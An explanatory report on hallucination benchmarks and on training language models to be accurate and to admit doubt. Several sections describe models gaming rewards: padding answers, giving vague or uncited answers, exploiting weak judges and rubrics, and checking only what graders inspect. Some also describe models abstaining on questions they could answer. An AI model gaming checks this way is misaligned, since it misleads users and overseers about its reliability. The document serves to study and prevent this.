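Test questions can also leak into training data, in which case a model may score well without being more accurate in general. To help developers, Artificial Analysis published 600 of its original questions and kept the rest private. This also allows a check for leaks, because a model trained on the published questions should do better on them than on the private ones. Across 86 models, the average net score was 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones. The two scores had a correlation of 0.991, so it is unlikely that any one model gained much from the published set. The comparison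 cannot detect a leak of the private questions, which a company receives whenever its model is tested through the company's own servers.

### Asking the same question again

Asking each question once cannot distinguish a model that always fails the same 3% of questions from one that has a 3% chance of failing any question, because both score 97%. If each question is asked four times, the first model still answers 97% of the questions correctly every time. The second does so for only 0.97⁴, or 89%, of them if its errors are independent. This matters because users can learn to avoid a model's fixed gaps but cannot predict random errors.

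In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind measured this kind of reliability by testing 18 models on 544 elementary questions, written in groups of four closely related variants. In one question, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The researchers compared whether a model could solve a group of variants at least once in four attempts with whether it solved the group consistently across attempts and variants.

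The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, and each solved every group at least once. They were consistently right on 80.5% to 92.4% of the groups, averaging 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the share of groups solved at least once and the share solved consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) identifies the top model as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with another OpenAI model second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third.

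These percentages do not show how often a model fails at everyday tasks. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts, so the test overrepresents questions that are hard for models. Most of the test has little to do with factual recall, and 73% of the wrong answers came from questions about what is visible in an image. The test also needs new questions selected in this way to stay useful. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models had made significant progress on the questions within six months, and invites the public to submit new ones that models still get wrong.

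The method works equally well for facts. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is its first report on the results. Fact checkers assessed by hand whether the repeated answers to 22 questions were accurate, up to date and consistent, whether they made their sources and uncertainty clear, and whether they were balanced on questions that matter to democracy. Accuracy needs a separate mark from consistency, because a model that names Sydney as Australia's capital every day is consistent but wrong.

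The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind some of the more sensitive topics. But some presented outdated information as current, or missed that a policy or a figure had changed. Several described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. One model abandoned a coherent answer. Because there were only 22 questions, the results are better evidence of the kinds of mistakes chatbots make than of how often they make them. Unlike tests with fixed answers, this one covers questions whose right answers change when a government changes a rule, so the tester has to update the key.

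### Checking a long text claim by claim

Marking an essay simply as right or wrong would tell a developer very little, since most essays contain both true and false statements. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, describe the usual solution, which is to divide the text into atomic claims, each stating a single fact, and to check them one at a time. Min and colleagues took this approach in FActScore in 2023. Suppose that a model writes the following about Ana Novak, the invented person whose birthday was missing from the training text:

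"Ana Novak is a Slovenian chemist, born in 1961, who won a national science prize in 1998 for her work on polymers."

A checker might find six claims here: that she is Slovenian, is a chemist, was born in 1961, won the prize, won it in 1998, and won it for work on polymers. If only the year of birth is wrong, the sentence has a precision of 5/6, or 83%. If she never won a prize, three of the six claims are false and precision falls to 50%, although the model has arguably made only one mistake. Scores are therefore comparable only between texts split into claims by the same procedure.

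Models can also raise their precision by being vague. "Ana Novak is a chemist whose work has attracted recognition" contains two claims, both easy to support, and gets 100% precision. Testers can guard against this by also measuring recall, the share of the facts a good answer should contain that appear in it. If the tester lists ten such facts in advance, the detailed sentence with one error might cover five of them, while the vague sentence might cover only one. But somebody has to decide which facts belong on the list.

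Checking claims by hand takes a long time, so Wei and colleagues automated it in 2024 with SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). A language model extracts claims that make sense on their own. For each claim, it writes up to five Google queries, reading the results of each before writing the next, and then decides whether the results support the claim. As Fan and colleagues point out, SAFE uses only the short snippets that the search engine displays. It can reject a true claim because the evidence is in a table deep inside a document, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous.

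The older tests also cover subjects that are too easy. On LongFact, the question set SAFE was designed for, OpenAI reported hallucination rates of around 1% for the GPT-5 family even without web access. With error rates this low, LongFact can no longer distinguish good models from better ones.

### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues made HalluHard harder by asking about specialised knowledge and by having each question begin a conversation. Of the 950 opening questions, 250 each are on legal cases, scientific research and medical guidelines, and 200 are on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The tested model has to cite sources for its factual claims, and the evaluation relies on those sources except in programming, where citations are rare. The judging procedure has four steps.

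1. A language model extracts claims that come with a citation, and the system picks up to five at random from each answer.
2. For each claim, a planning model searches the web for up to five rounds and stops when it has enough evidence.
3. The system downloads the full text of the most promising sources, including PDFs, and selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. A judge, GPT-5-mini, decides whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim.

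A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either part of the last step. The hallucination rate is the share of checkable claims that fail. AA-Omniscience defines its hallucination rate differently. For programming, the judge reads each answer as a whole and marks it as a hallucination if it installs, imports or calls anything that does not exist.

Checking whether a source exists would miss many of the errors. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model writes that SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge", and correctly references a real paper. But SimpleQA's designers required answers that do not change over time. A reader who clicked on the link and found a paper on the right subject could easily conclude that the claim was sound.

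To save money, the published results cover only 100 of the opening questions in each subject except programming, where they cover all 200. Without web search, the average hallucination rate was 60.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 53.8% for GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode. The test counts a true claim with an invented reference as a hallucination, and models working from memory are bad at references, so these rates do not show that more than half of the claims were false. The test also passes false claims that a model correctly cites to a mistaken source.

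A test of single questions would miss some of the errors. In three of the four subjects, hallucination rates tended to rise as the conversation went on. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer appeared again later, apparently because the model relied on its own earlier text. In programming, the hallucination rate fell, which Fan and colleagues attribute to narrower follow-up questions.

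In a smaller experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues asked models about artworks and research papers that do not exist, and about obscure ones that do, such as paintings by little-known artists in local galleries. The models declined to answer much more often about the invented items and tended to give false answers about the obscure ones. This fits the research on name recognition, in which a familiar name could trigger an answer even when the model lacked the fact. A test of abstention that used only invented names would therefore overestimate how reliably a model declines questions it can't answer.

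### What web search changes

With web search, models can answer most short factual questions. GPT-5 without search got 49% of SimpleQA's questions right in Kalai and colleagues' experiment, while GPT-5-thinking with search reached 95.1% in a figure that Fan and colleagues cite. The two tests were not identical, but that cannot explain such a large difference. There is little room for further improvement on SimpleQA, because about 3% of its questions contain errors, by its designers' estimate.

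Models that can search still need to recall facts. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a model asked about MCP, which in software usually means the Model Context Protocol. If the model has never learned this, it may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and retrieve material on the wrong subject.

Fan and colleagues' results for longer answers are more mixed. The table shows hallucination rates with and without search.

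| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking | With search | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search reduced the rate by a third to two-thirds for research and medicine. But with search, GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse on legal cases and Opus 4.5 on programming. The averages call for caution because they combine a share of claims in three subjects with a share of whole answers in the fourth.

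For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often the reference itself was wrong. Search reduced this from 28.1% to 6.4% of claims for GPT-5.2-thinking, and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5. The remaining errors, found by subtracting these figures from the totals in the table, are claims that cite a real source that does not support them. Search barely changed the share of these claims for GPT-5.2-thinking, from 47% to 46%, but roughly halved it for Opus 4.5, from 45% to 23%.

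Fan and colleagues offer two explanations. First, many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found, so a model may have cited a paper after seeing little more than its title and a summary. Second, GPT cited research papers more often, while Claude cited many more encyclopedic pages, which are easier to read and report correctly. Opus 4.5's lower rate may therefore be due partly to easier sources and partly to more careful reading.

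More reasoning does not reliably make up for a lack of sources to read. On legal cases without search, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 28.8% with a little, then rose to 33.5% at the medium setting and fell to 25.7% at the highest. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Models that reasoned longer also made more claims and cited more sources, which gave them more chances to make errors.

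These figures date from February 2026, before Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, so they are a poor guide to how often current models make such errors. The distinction between a source that exists and one that supports the claim is still useful. A user can apply it to any model by opening a few of its citations and looking for a sentence that supports the claim.

### Errors by the judge

When a language model grades answers, its mistakes affect the score. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check about 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, which took around ten hours. The students agreed on 92.5% of the decisions about whether a source supported a claim. The HalluHard judge agreed with their joint verdict on 87.9%, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. The gap is only six or seven claims, all in one subject, so it is weak evidence that reading full texts makes a better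 judge. Both judges agreed with the students at least 94% of the time on whether the reference was correct.

A judge with this level of accuracy can compare models that make many mistakes, but is much less useful for models that make few. Let h be the true share of unsupported claims, and suppose that the judge gets a fraction e of its decisions wrong, whether or not the claim is supported. The measured rate is then

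m = h(1 − e) + (1 − h)e = h + e(1 − 2h)

With e at 12%, a true rate of 30% is measured as 35%, which is close enough for most purposes, but a true rate of 5% is measured as 16%, and a true rate of 1% as 13%. A developer who cut unsupported claims by four-fifths, from 5% to 1%, would see the measured rate fall by only about a fifth. Real judges are unlikely to make both kinds of mistake equally often, so testers should have people check a sample of the claims the judge accepted and a sample of those it rejected, and use the results to correct the measured rate.

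Using several judges can reduce random errors, but not errors that all of them share. Artificial Analysis uses three judges to grade each document in its version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, in which AI systems produce complete legal documents. A document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement, so the score is not an average over claims. This rule suits a legal memo, where one invented precedent can ruin the argument, but a single mistaken judgment can also reduce a good document's score to zero.

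HalluHard's judge also misses uncited claims, because its first step extracts only claims that come with a citation. The instructions ask models to cite sources for their factual claims, but a model could improve its score without becoming more accurate by leaving its most doubtful statements uncited. The judge might also fail to catch the fault that Full Fact found in answers about the United Kingdom, which is giving one nation's rule as if it applied across the whole country. Such a sentence may match its source almost word for word and still misinform readers in the other nations.

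## Training models to be accurate and to admit doubt

A developer can use any of these measurements as a reward in reinforcement learning. The choice of measurement matters more in training than in testing, because training makes the model do more of whatever raises the score, including padding its answers with easy facts or declining questions it could have answered. Since 2025 researchers have tried rewarding models for stating their confidence honestly, abstaining instead of guessing, writing long answers that pass a fact check, and finding the right evidence before answering. A typical 2023 method collected answers in advance, ranked them by accuracy and trained the model on the better ones. The newer methods score answers the model writes during training, so the reward reflects its current mistakes.

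Most of these experiments use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question the model writes a group of answers, and each answer receives a reward r. The software then calculates each answer's advantage:

A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

Some versions leave out the division. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer in the group has the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

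### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to follow each answer with a confidence q between 0 and 1. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

The first term pays for being right. The second is the Brier score, a penalty that comes from weather forecasting and grows with the distance between the stated confidence and the outcome. If the answer has a true chance p of being right, the expected reward is

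p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its chance of being right, p, and the reward is then p². The model can therefore raise its reward both by reporting its confidence honestly and by finding answers that are more likely to be right. For example, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the model states a confidence of 0.6, but only 0.20 if it claims to be certain. If the model learns enough to raise that chance to 90% and states 0.9, it earns 0.81 on average.

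The correctness term keeps a model from scoring well by giving deliberately wrong answers with a stated confidence of 0. Two earlier methods rewarded calibration alone. Under the Brier penalty by itself, an answer with a 60% chance of being right, honestly reported as 60%, loses 0.24 points on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 loses nothing. Some penalties still reward this strategy even with a correctness term. Suppose the model gets 1 point for being right, plus ln q for a right answer or ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is its stated confidence. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right then earns 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0. The wrong answer scores better whenever the honest one has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded penalty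 avoids the problem as long as correctness has enough weight.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 examples from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. To create real uncertainty, they removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the examples and both from another third. The table compares the results with those of ordinary training on correctness. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers, measured within ten bands of answers grouped by confidence.

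| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the calibration reward lowered accuracy by about one point and nearly eliminated the calibration error. On subjects outside the training data, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was still 21 percentage points, so a developer can't assume that a model calibrated on one kind of question will be calibrated on another. The prompt also asked the model to write an analysis of its doubts. When Damani and colleagues gave this instruction to the model trained only on correctness, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

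### When the confidence figure is uninformative

A model that is right 62% of the time and always states a confidence of 62% has a calibration error of zero, but its users can't tell which answers to trust. AUROC here measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and a score of 0.50 is no better than chance. On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues' model scored 0.69, while the model trained only on correctness scored 0.50.

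Later experiments were less successful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested the same reward and two related ones on mathematics. Calibration error improved, but AUROC got worse during training. The models tried very few different confidence scores per question, so reinforcement learning had little to compare. Fine-tuning them on calibration beforehand doubled the number of scores they tried and improved both measures.

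*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a plainer failure with a similar reward. Over 437 training steps, the average confidence of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. These runs were only lightly tuned, so they are weak evidence against the method. They do suggest plotting the spread of confidence figures during training and stopping the run if the model keeps giving the same one.

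Fine-tuning a model on written uncertainty analysis before the main training can damage its other skills. Damani and colleagues tried this with 500 examples before training a model on mathematics. On tests in other subjects, calibration error fell from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy also fell from 50.9% to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%. They suspect the fine-tuning overwrote earlier abilities. Accuracy on mathematics barely changed, so a developer who tested only on mathematics would have missed the drop.

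### From confidence to abstention

A developer can turn stated confidence into abstention by hiding every answer whose confidence is below a threshold t. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) scores the result by giving 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. This is Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule on a different scale. Since the model answers only at thresholds up to its confidence q, adding up this score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

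∫₀^q (c − t) dt = cq − q²/2

This is half of Damani and colleagues' reward, which equals 2cq − q² because c² = c when c is 0 or 1. Their reward therefore trains the model for every threshold at once. The same model could serve a pharmacist who wants only answers with confidence above 95% and a quiz writer who accepts 40%, if its confidence figures are accurate on both subjects.

The alternative is to train the model itself to abstain. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. AA-Omniscience uses the same scoring rule, under which answering scores better on average than abstaining only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

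Suppose a model is trained using GRPO with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. If it answers a question four times, with three wrong answers and one abstention, the average reward is −0.75, so the abstention has a positive advantage and becomes more likely. If two answers are right, one is wrong and one is an abstention, the average is 0.25 and the abstention becomes less likely. A two-way reward that gives −1 to everything except a right answer would give no training signal in the first case, because all four rewards would be the same.

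Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B when the prompt included retrieved documents.

| Reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Two-way | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with the two-way reward, the three-way reward halved the wrong answers and lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. The results were also favourable without retrieved documents. Averaged over four sets of questions, a Qwen model's wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9% and its right answers from 22.7% to 18.6%. The model avoided about twelve wrong answers for each right one it lost, but it lost nearly a fifth of its right answers.

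Fine-tuning a model on examples of abstention can make it decline many questions it could have answered. Wei and colleagues asked a model each training question 256 times and, if it never got the answer right, taught it to reply "I don't know" to that question. The resulting model declined 91.3% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, although it could solve 83% of them before the fine-tuning. The model trained with the three-way reward declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

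### How abstention gets out of control

The three-way reward can also make a model decline almost every question. According to *KARL* (2026), this risk is greatest early in training, when most of the groups that affect abstention contain only wrong answers and abstentions. These groups push the model towards "I don't know", and the habit can spread to questions it could have learned to answer. Once the model abstains in every attempt at a question, all the rewards are 0, so the advantages are too, and training cannot undo the habit.

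An inaccurate answer checker can have a similar effect. Wei and colleagues normally used a language model to judge answers. When they replaced it with a simple rule-based check, the trained model got almost nothing right and 3.6% of the questions wrong, so it must have abstained on about 96%. The rule probably rejected right answers in unexpected wording. If a checker accepts "Canberra" but rejects "Canberra, in the Australian Capital Territory", training can teach the model to abstain even on questions it could answer correctly. Someone who counted only the wrong answers would mistake this for an improvement.

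Adjusting the reward for abstention may not give fine control over when a model abstains. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention a, a model that maximises its reward answers when its chance of being right is above (1 + a)/2. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) varied a in separate training runs. At −1, where abstaining earns the same as a wrong answer, the models answered nearly everything. At −0.9, they should have declined only questions on which their chance of being right was below 5%, but the number they answered dropped sharply. Raising a from −0.9 to 0 changed their behaviour little, although the ideal threshold rose from 5% to 50%.

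The questions may partly explain this. If a model usually either knows a fact or has no idea, its confidence will fall between 5% and 50% on few questions, so moving the threshold within that range changes little. Wei and colleagues did find a gradual effect when they tried three rewards for abstaining. As the reward rose from −0.5 to 0 to 0.5, abstention rose from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7%, and the share of right answers fell from 57.7% to 50.5%.

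*TIAR* (2026) instead makes the abstention reward depend on the question. It estimates the model's chance of success from the group of answers, and abstaining earns 1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. The paper criticises the three-way reward for treating all questions as equally difficult. This criticism seems unfair, because a fixed threshold still lets a model answer easy questions and decline hard ones. *TIAR*'s reward also has its break-even point at 50%. It differs in how strongly training pushes the model to either side of that point, and a stronger push on hard questions might make an early collapse more likely.

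A confidence reward avoids this trap because the model always gives an answer that can be right or wrong. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026), a theoretical paper on the collapse, names Damani and colleagues' method as the closest to its own remedy, but adds that correctness must carry more weight than calibration. A likely reason is that the expected reward for an honest answer, p², is nearly flat when p is small. Raising the chance of a correct answer to a hard question from 0 to 10% adds only 0.01 points, so the reward gives little incentive to improve. Doubling the weight on correctness changes the expected reward to p + p², and the same improvement then adds 0.11 points.

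### Rewards for long answers

An essay may contain dozens of claims, and the reward has to score them all with one number. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used VeriScore, which checks claims against web search results much as SAFE does. If the search results support F of the T claims, the main part of their reward is F/(T + 1). Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a binary reward, which is 1 if nothing in the answer contradicts the retrieved documents and 0 otherwise.

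The sentence about Ana Novak, which contains six claims and gives the wrong year for her birth, shows how differently the two rewards work. Suppose the documents contain the correct year.

| Answer | Supported claims | F/(T + 1) | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original sentence | 5 of 6 | 0.71 | 0 |
| The same sentence without the year | 5 of 5 | 0.83 | 1 |
| The original sentence plus ten true facts about polymers | 15 of 16 | 0.88 | 0 |
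| "Ana Novak is a chemist." | 1 of 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| "I don't know." | none | 0 | 1 |

The claim-counting reward gives a model more for padding its answer than for removing an error, and the binary reward scores a single vague sentence as highly as a detailed, accurate biography. Both weaknesses appeared in the experiments.

### Padding

In an early run by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It wrote that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. To discourage such answers, they added a bonus when a language model rated the answer better than the original model's. They also tested a bonus for the number of supported claims. The table gives averages over six sets of questions for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column shows how often a separate judge, GPT-4o, chose the trained model's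 answer over the original model's.

| Reward | Supported share of claims | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| F/(T + 1) | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| With a bonus for detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| With a bonus for quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The model in the third row has the best accuracy figures but the least popular answers. A developer who tracked only factual precision and detail would have chosen it. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose the model in the last row, which gave up a little precision and was slightly more popular than the original. They did not have people check these results because checking long answers is expensive.

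*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), a reproducibility study, casts doubt on how well the quality bonus works. It found that in FactGRPO, a reward of this type, the relevance term contributed little to the total. For every method that answered at length, about two-fifths of the long answers contained true but irrelevant claims, and the reward rose with the number of such claims. The study found a more basic fault in another method, KnowRL. On open questions, only one of the three parts of its reward carried any signal, because one part looked up Wikipedia pages by title, which ordinary questions don't have, and another looked for format markers that the model never produced. Printing each part of the reward for a few dozen answers before training would reveal faults like these.

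### Short and vague answers

The binary reward removes the benefit of padding, since extra claims can only add risk. If each of 20 claims is independently 95% likely to pass the check, the whole answer passes only 36% of the time, while an answer with 10 such claims passes 60% of the time. The safest answer says almost nothing. To prevent this, Chen, Asai and colleagues trained the model to maximise

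reward − β · KL

where KL measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model, and β sets the weight of this penalty. In one comparison, the model exploited the reward with very short, uninformative answers when β was 0.001. It kept its answers informative when β was 0.003.

With a suitable penalty, the share of incorrect claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. Its biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so the claims it dropped were mostly wrong. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, it abstained 55.2% of the time, and the share of right answers among those it gave rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the prompt required a guess, it did as well as before, so it had not lost the facts it now left out.

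A VeriScore reward reduced incorrect claims almost as much, to 40.6%, but did more harm to the model's general usefulness. On AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares answers to everyday requests, the score fell from 54.7 to 42.2 with the VeriScore reward, but only to 53.9 with the binary reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues describe no quality bonus in this comparison, so it may understate how well a claim-counting reward can work. They also stopped training whenever the model lost more than 10% on any of ten tests of general ability, so the binary reward was not solely responsible for preserving the model's skills.

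The binary reward penalises only claims that the retrieved documents contradict. If the model invents a prize for Ana Novak and none of those documents mentions her prizes, the invention goes unpenalised. Chen, Asai and colleagues chose this rule so that the model would not be penalised for a true claim when the search failed. A developer who uses this reward should therefore test separately on obscure subjects, where documents are least likely to contradict an invention.

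### Judges that a model can exploit

A simpler option is to let a language model grade the whole answer without looking anything up. When Chen, Asai and colleagues tried this, the share of incorrect claims rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. A reward like this teaches a model to write answers that look thorough.

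Giving the judge a detailed list of criteria helps only partly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that models learned to satisfy a weak judge in ways that stronger judges rejected. Strong judges reduced this problem, but the trained model still met more of the listed criteria while getting worse at things the list omitted, such as factual precision, relevance and conciseness. Without the list, judges of the same strength preferred the original model's answers. Comparing scores with and without the criteria is therefore a useful check, because a model that improves only on the listed criteria has probably learned to satisfy them without giving better answers overall.

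Reliable checking is slow, which is one reason developers are tempted to use weak judges. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running the checks in parallel, using 32 high-end processors for the fact-checking alone. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids searching during training. It prepares a checklist of verified facts that the original model can already express, and uses a separately trained model to estimate whether other claims are true. The checklist discourages vague answers by rewarding coverage of those facts, but the model being trained could learn to exploit mistakes made by the model that estimates truth.

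### Training a model to search and verify

Giving a model retrieved documents does not by itself reduce its wrong answers. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, before the Llama model was trained with the three-way reward, retrieval raised its average accuracy from 32.1% to 37.7%, but wrong answers rose slightly, from 53.1% to 54.1%, because the model abstained less. After that training, retrieval raised accuracy from 31.0% to 44.4% and reduced wrong answers from 20.5% to 18.8%. The model apparently had to learn when the documents were good enough to answer from.

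Rewarding only the final answer is a slow way to teach a model to find evidence. Suppose an answer depends on three passages in a long document, and the model has a 10% chance of picking out each one. It finds all three only once in a thousand attempts, and finding two brings no reward. *LongRLVR* (2026) adds a reward for selecting the right passages. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 88.9 on RULER-QA, a test of questions about long documents, compared with 73.2 when only the answer was rewarded. The method needs training data with the relevant passages already marked, which is easy to produce for artificial tests but expensive for real research.

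A model can also reach the right verdict without fully checking the claim. *Veri-R1* (2025) trains models to search for evidence and then label a claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. A model might look up only whether Ana Novak is Slovenian and then declare the whole sentence about her supported. If the sentence happens to be true, a reward for the verdict alone would reinforce this shortcut. *Veri-R1* therefore also rewards the evidence the model finds, and it ties credit for the verdict to retrieving at least half of the passages that a full check requires. This standard is lenient, since the search may still miss the passage that refutes the claim.

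Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that 44.7% of the claims in DeepSeek-R1's long answers were supported, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart. They suspect that training on mathematics and code had neglected factual accuracy. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) addresses this by checking each sentence of the reasoning against evidence and adding the average score to the reward for the final answer. This average has the same weakness as the claim-counting reward, because a model can raise it with true sentences that don't help solve the problem.

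There is less evidence for training models to search than for the other methods. Most of it concerns short answers, fixed verdicts or documents that the researchers supplied. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues left long answers with live search to future work, although that is where HalluHard found many citations to real sources that did not support the claim. Calculating a suitable reward would require opening each cited source and checking whether it supports the claim, which would take about as much work as running HalluHard's judge on every training answer.

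### What developers are known to use

Researchers at Meta worked on *TruthRL* and *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, and researchers at the Allen Institute for AI helped develop the binary reward. The experiments used open models, mostly small ones, and don't show how any company trains its products. By May 2026, *Only Say What You Know* (2026) was using both long-answer rewards as baselines for a new method, so later research has at least taken them up.

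Wei and colleagues also compared a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, trained with their reward, with GPT-5 on CRAG. GPT-5 gave more right answers than the Llama model (67.0% against 57.9%) but also more wrong ones (24.7% against 17.3%). Some newer commercial models abstain more readily, as Gemini 4 Argon's low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience indicates. Such a score could come from a three-way reward, a confidence threshold or a safeguard outside the model, and the score alone doesn't show which.

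## Telling concern for accuracy from behaviour learned to pass a test

Gemini 4 Argon's low hallucination rate comes from a benchmark of short factual questions. Someone who asks a model for a family history that nobody will check needs to know whether the model is still accurate when it isn't being tested. People often phrase this as whether the model cares about the truth.

We can test whether a model cares about accuracy if we define caring functionally, by what the model does. In this sense, a model cares about accuracy if it has a disposition to get content right that holds when nobody checks, in tasks unlike those in its training, and when being accurate means a lower score, a disappointed user or a long search through documents. Two models could make equally few mistakes on a test of cited claims even though only one has this disposition. That model opens every source before citing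 it, while the other has learned that graders open only the first few links, so it checks only those.

Caring in this sense comes in degrees, and a model may care more about accuracy in medicine than in local history. Caring also differs from ability, since a careful researcher with poor sources will still make mistakes. The definition leaves open whether the model feels anything. It also allows experiments to support or undermine the Glasgow philosophers' charge that language models are indifferent to truth.

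### Honesty as part of a character

Calibration rewards train one behaviour that a program can score. Anthropic and OpenAI also describe the behaviour they want in long public documents, which they use in training. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) sets a standard of honesty higher than most people's. Claude should not tell even white lies, such as claiming to love an unwelcome gift. It should sincerely assert only what it believes, and its confidence should match the evidence, even when that conflicts with the position of an official scientific body. Anthropic also considers a deliberately vague answer dishonest if it is given to avoid controversy or placate someone.

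A model could meet the rule about sincerity and still be careless, because it might believe claims without checking them. Anthropic addresses this by including self-deception in its account of honesty. It writes that honesty is partly the practice of "continually tracking the truth", which is the part of the constitution closest to the functional definition. The honesty rules apply only to sincere assertions, so Claude can write a persuasive essay, explain what a tarot card means or set a novel in an Australia whose capital is Sydney without being dishonest.

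In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) ranks the possible outcomes of a question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Ordinary accuracy scoring treats the last three alike. Kalai and colleagues' rule puts abstention above a wrong answer but ignores hedging. OpenAI's ranking distinguishes all five, though it doesn't say how much better each outcome is than the next, and a model's best policy depends on that. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 1, 0.7, 0, −0.5 and −2 points. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected scores are

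confident: p − 2(1 − p)

hedged: 0.7p − 0.5(1 − p)

A hedged answer scores better than no answer when the probability that the answer is correct, p, is above 42%, and a confident answer scores better than a hedged one when p is above 83%. With a smaller penalty for confident errors, the model should hedge less.

OpenAI illustrates the policy with MD5 hashes, strings of 32 characters that a program calculates from a text. The hash of "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, so a model may have memorised it and can give it. For "gremlin", the model should say that it isn't sure and recommend a tool. OpenAI also considers a wrong hash introduced by "I believe" a violation, though a less serious one than the same hash given without the qualification.

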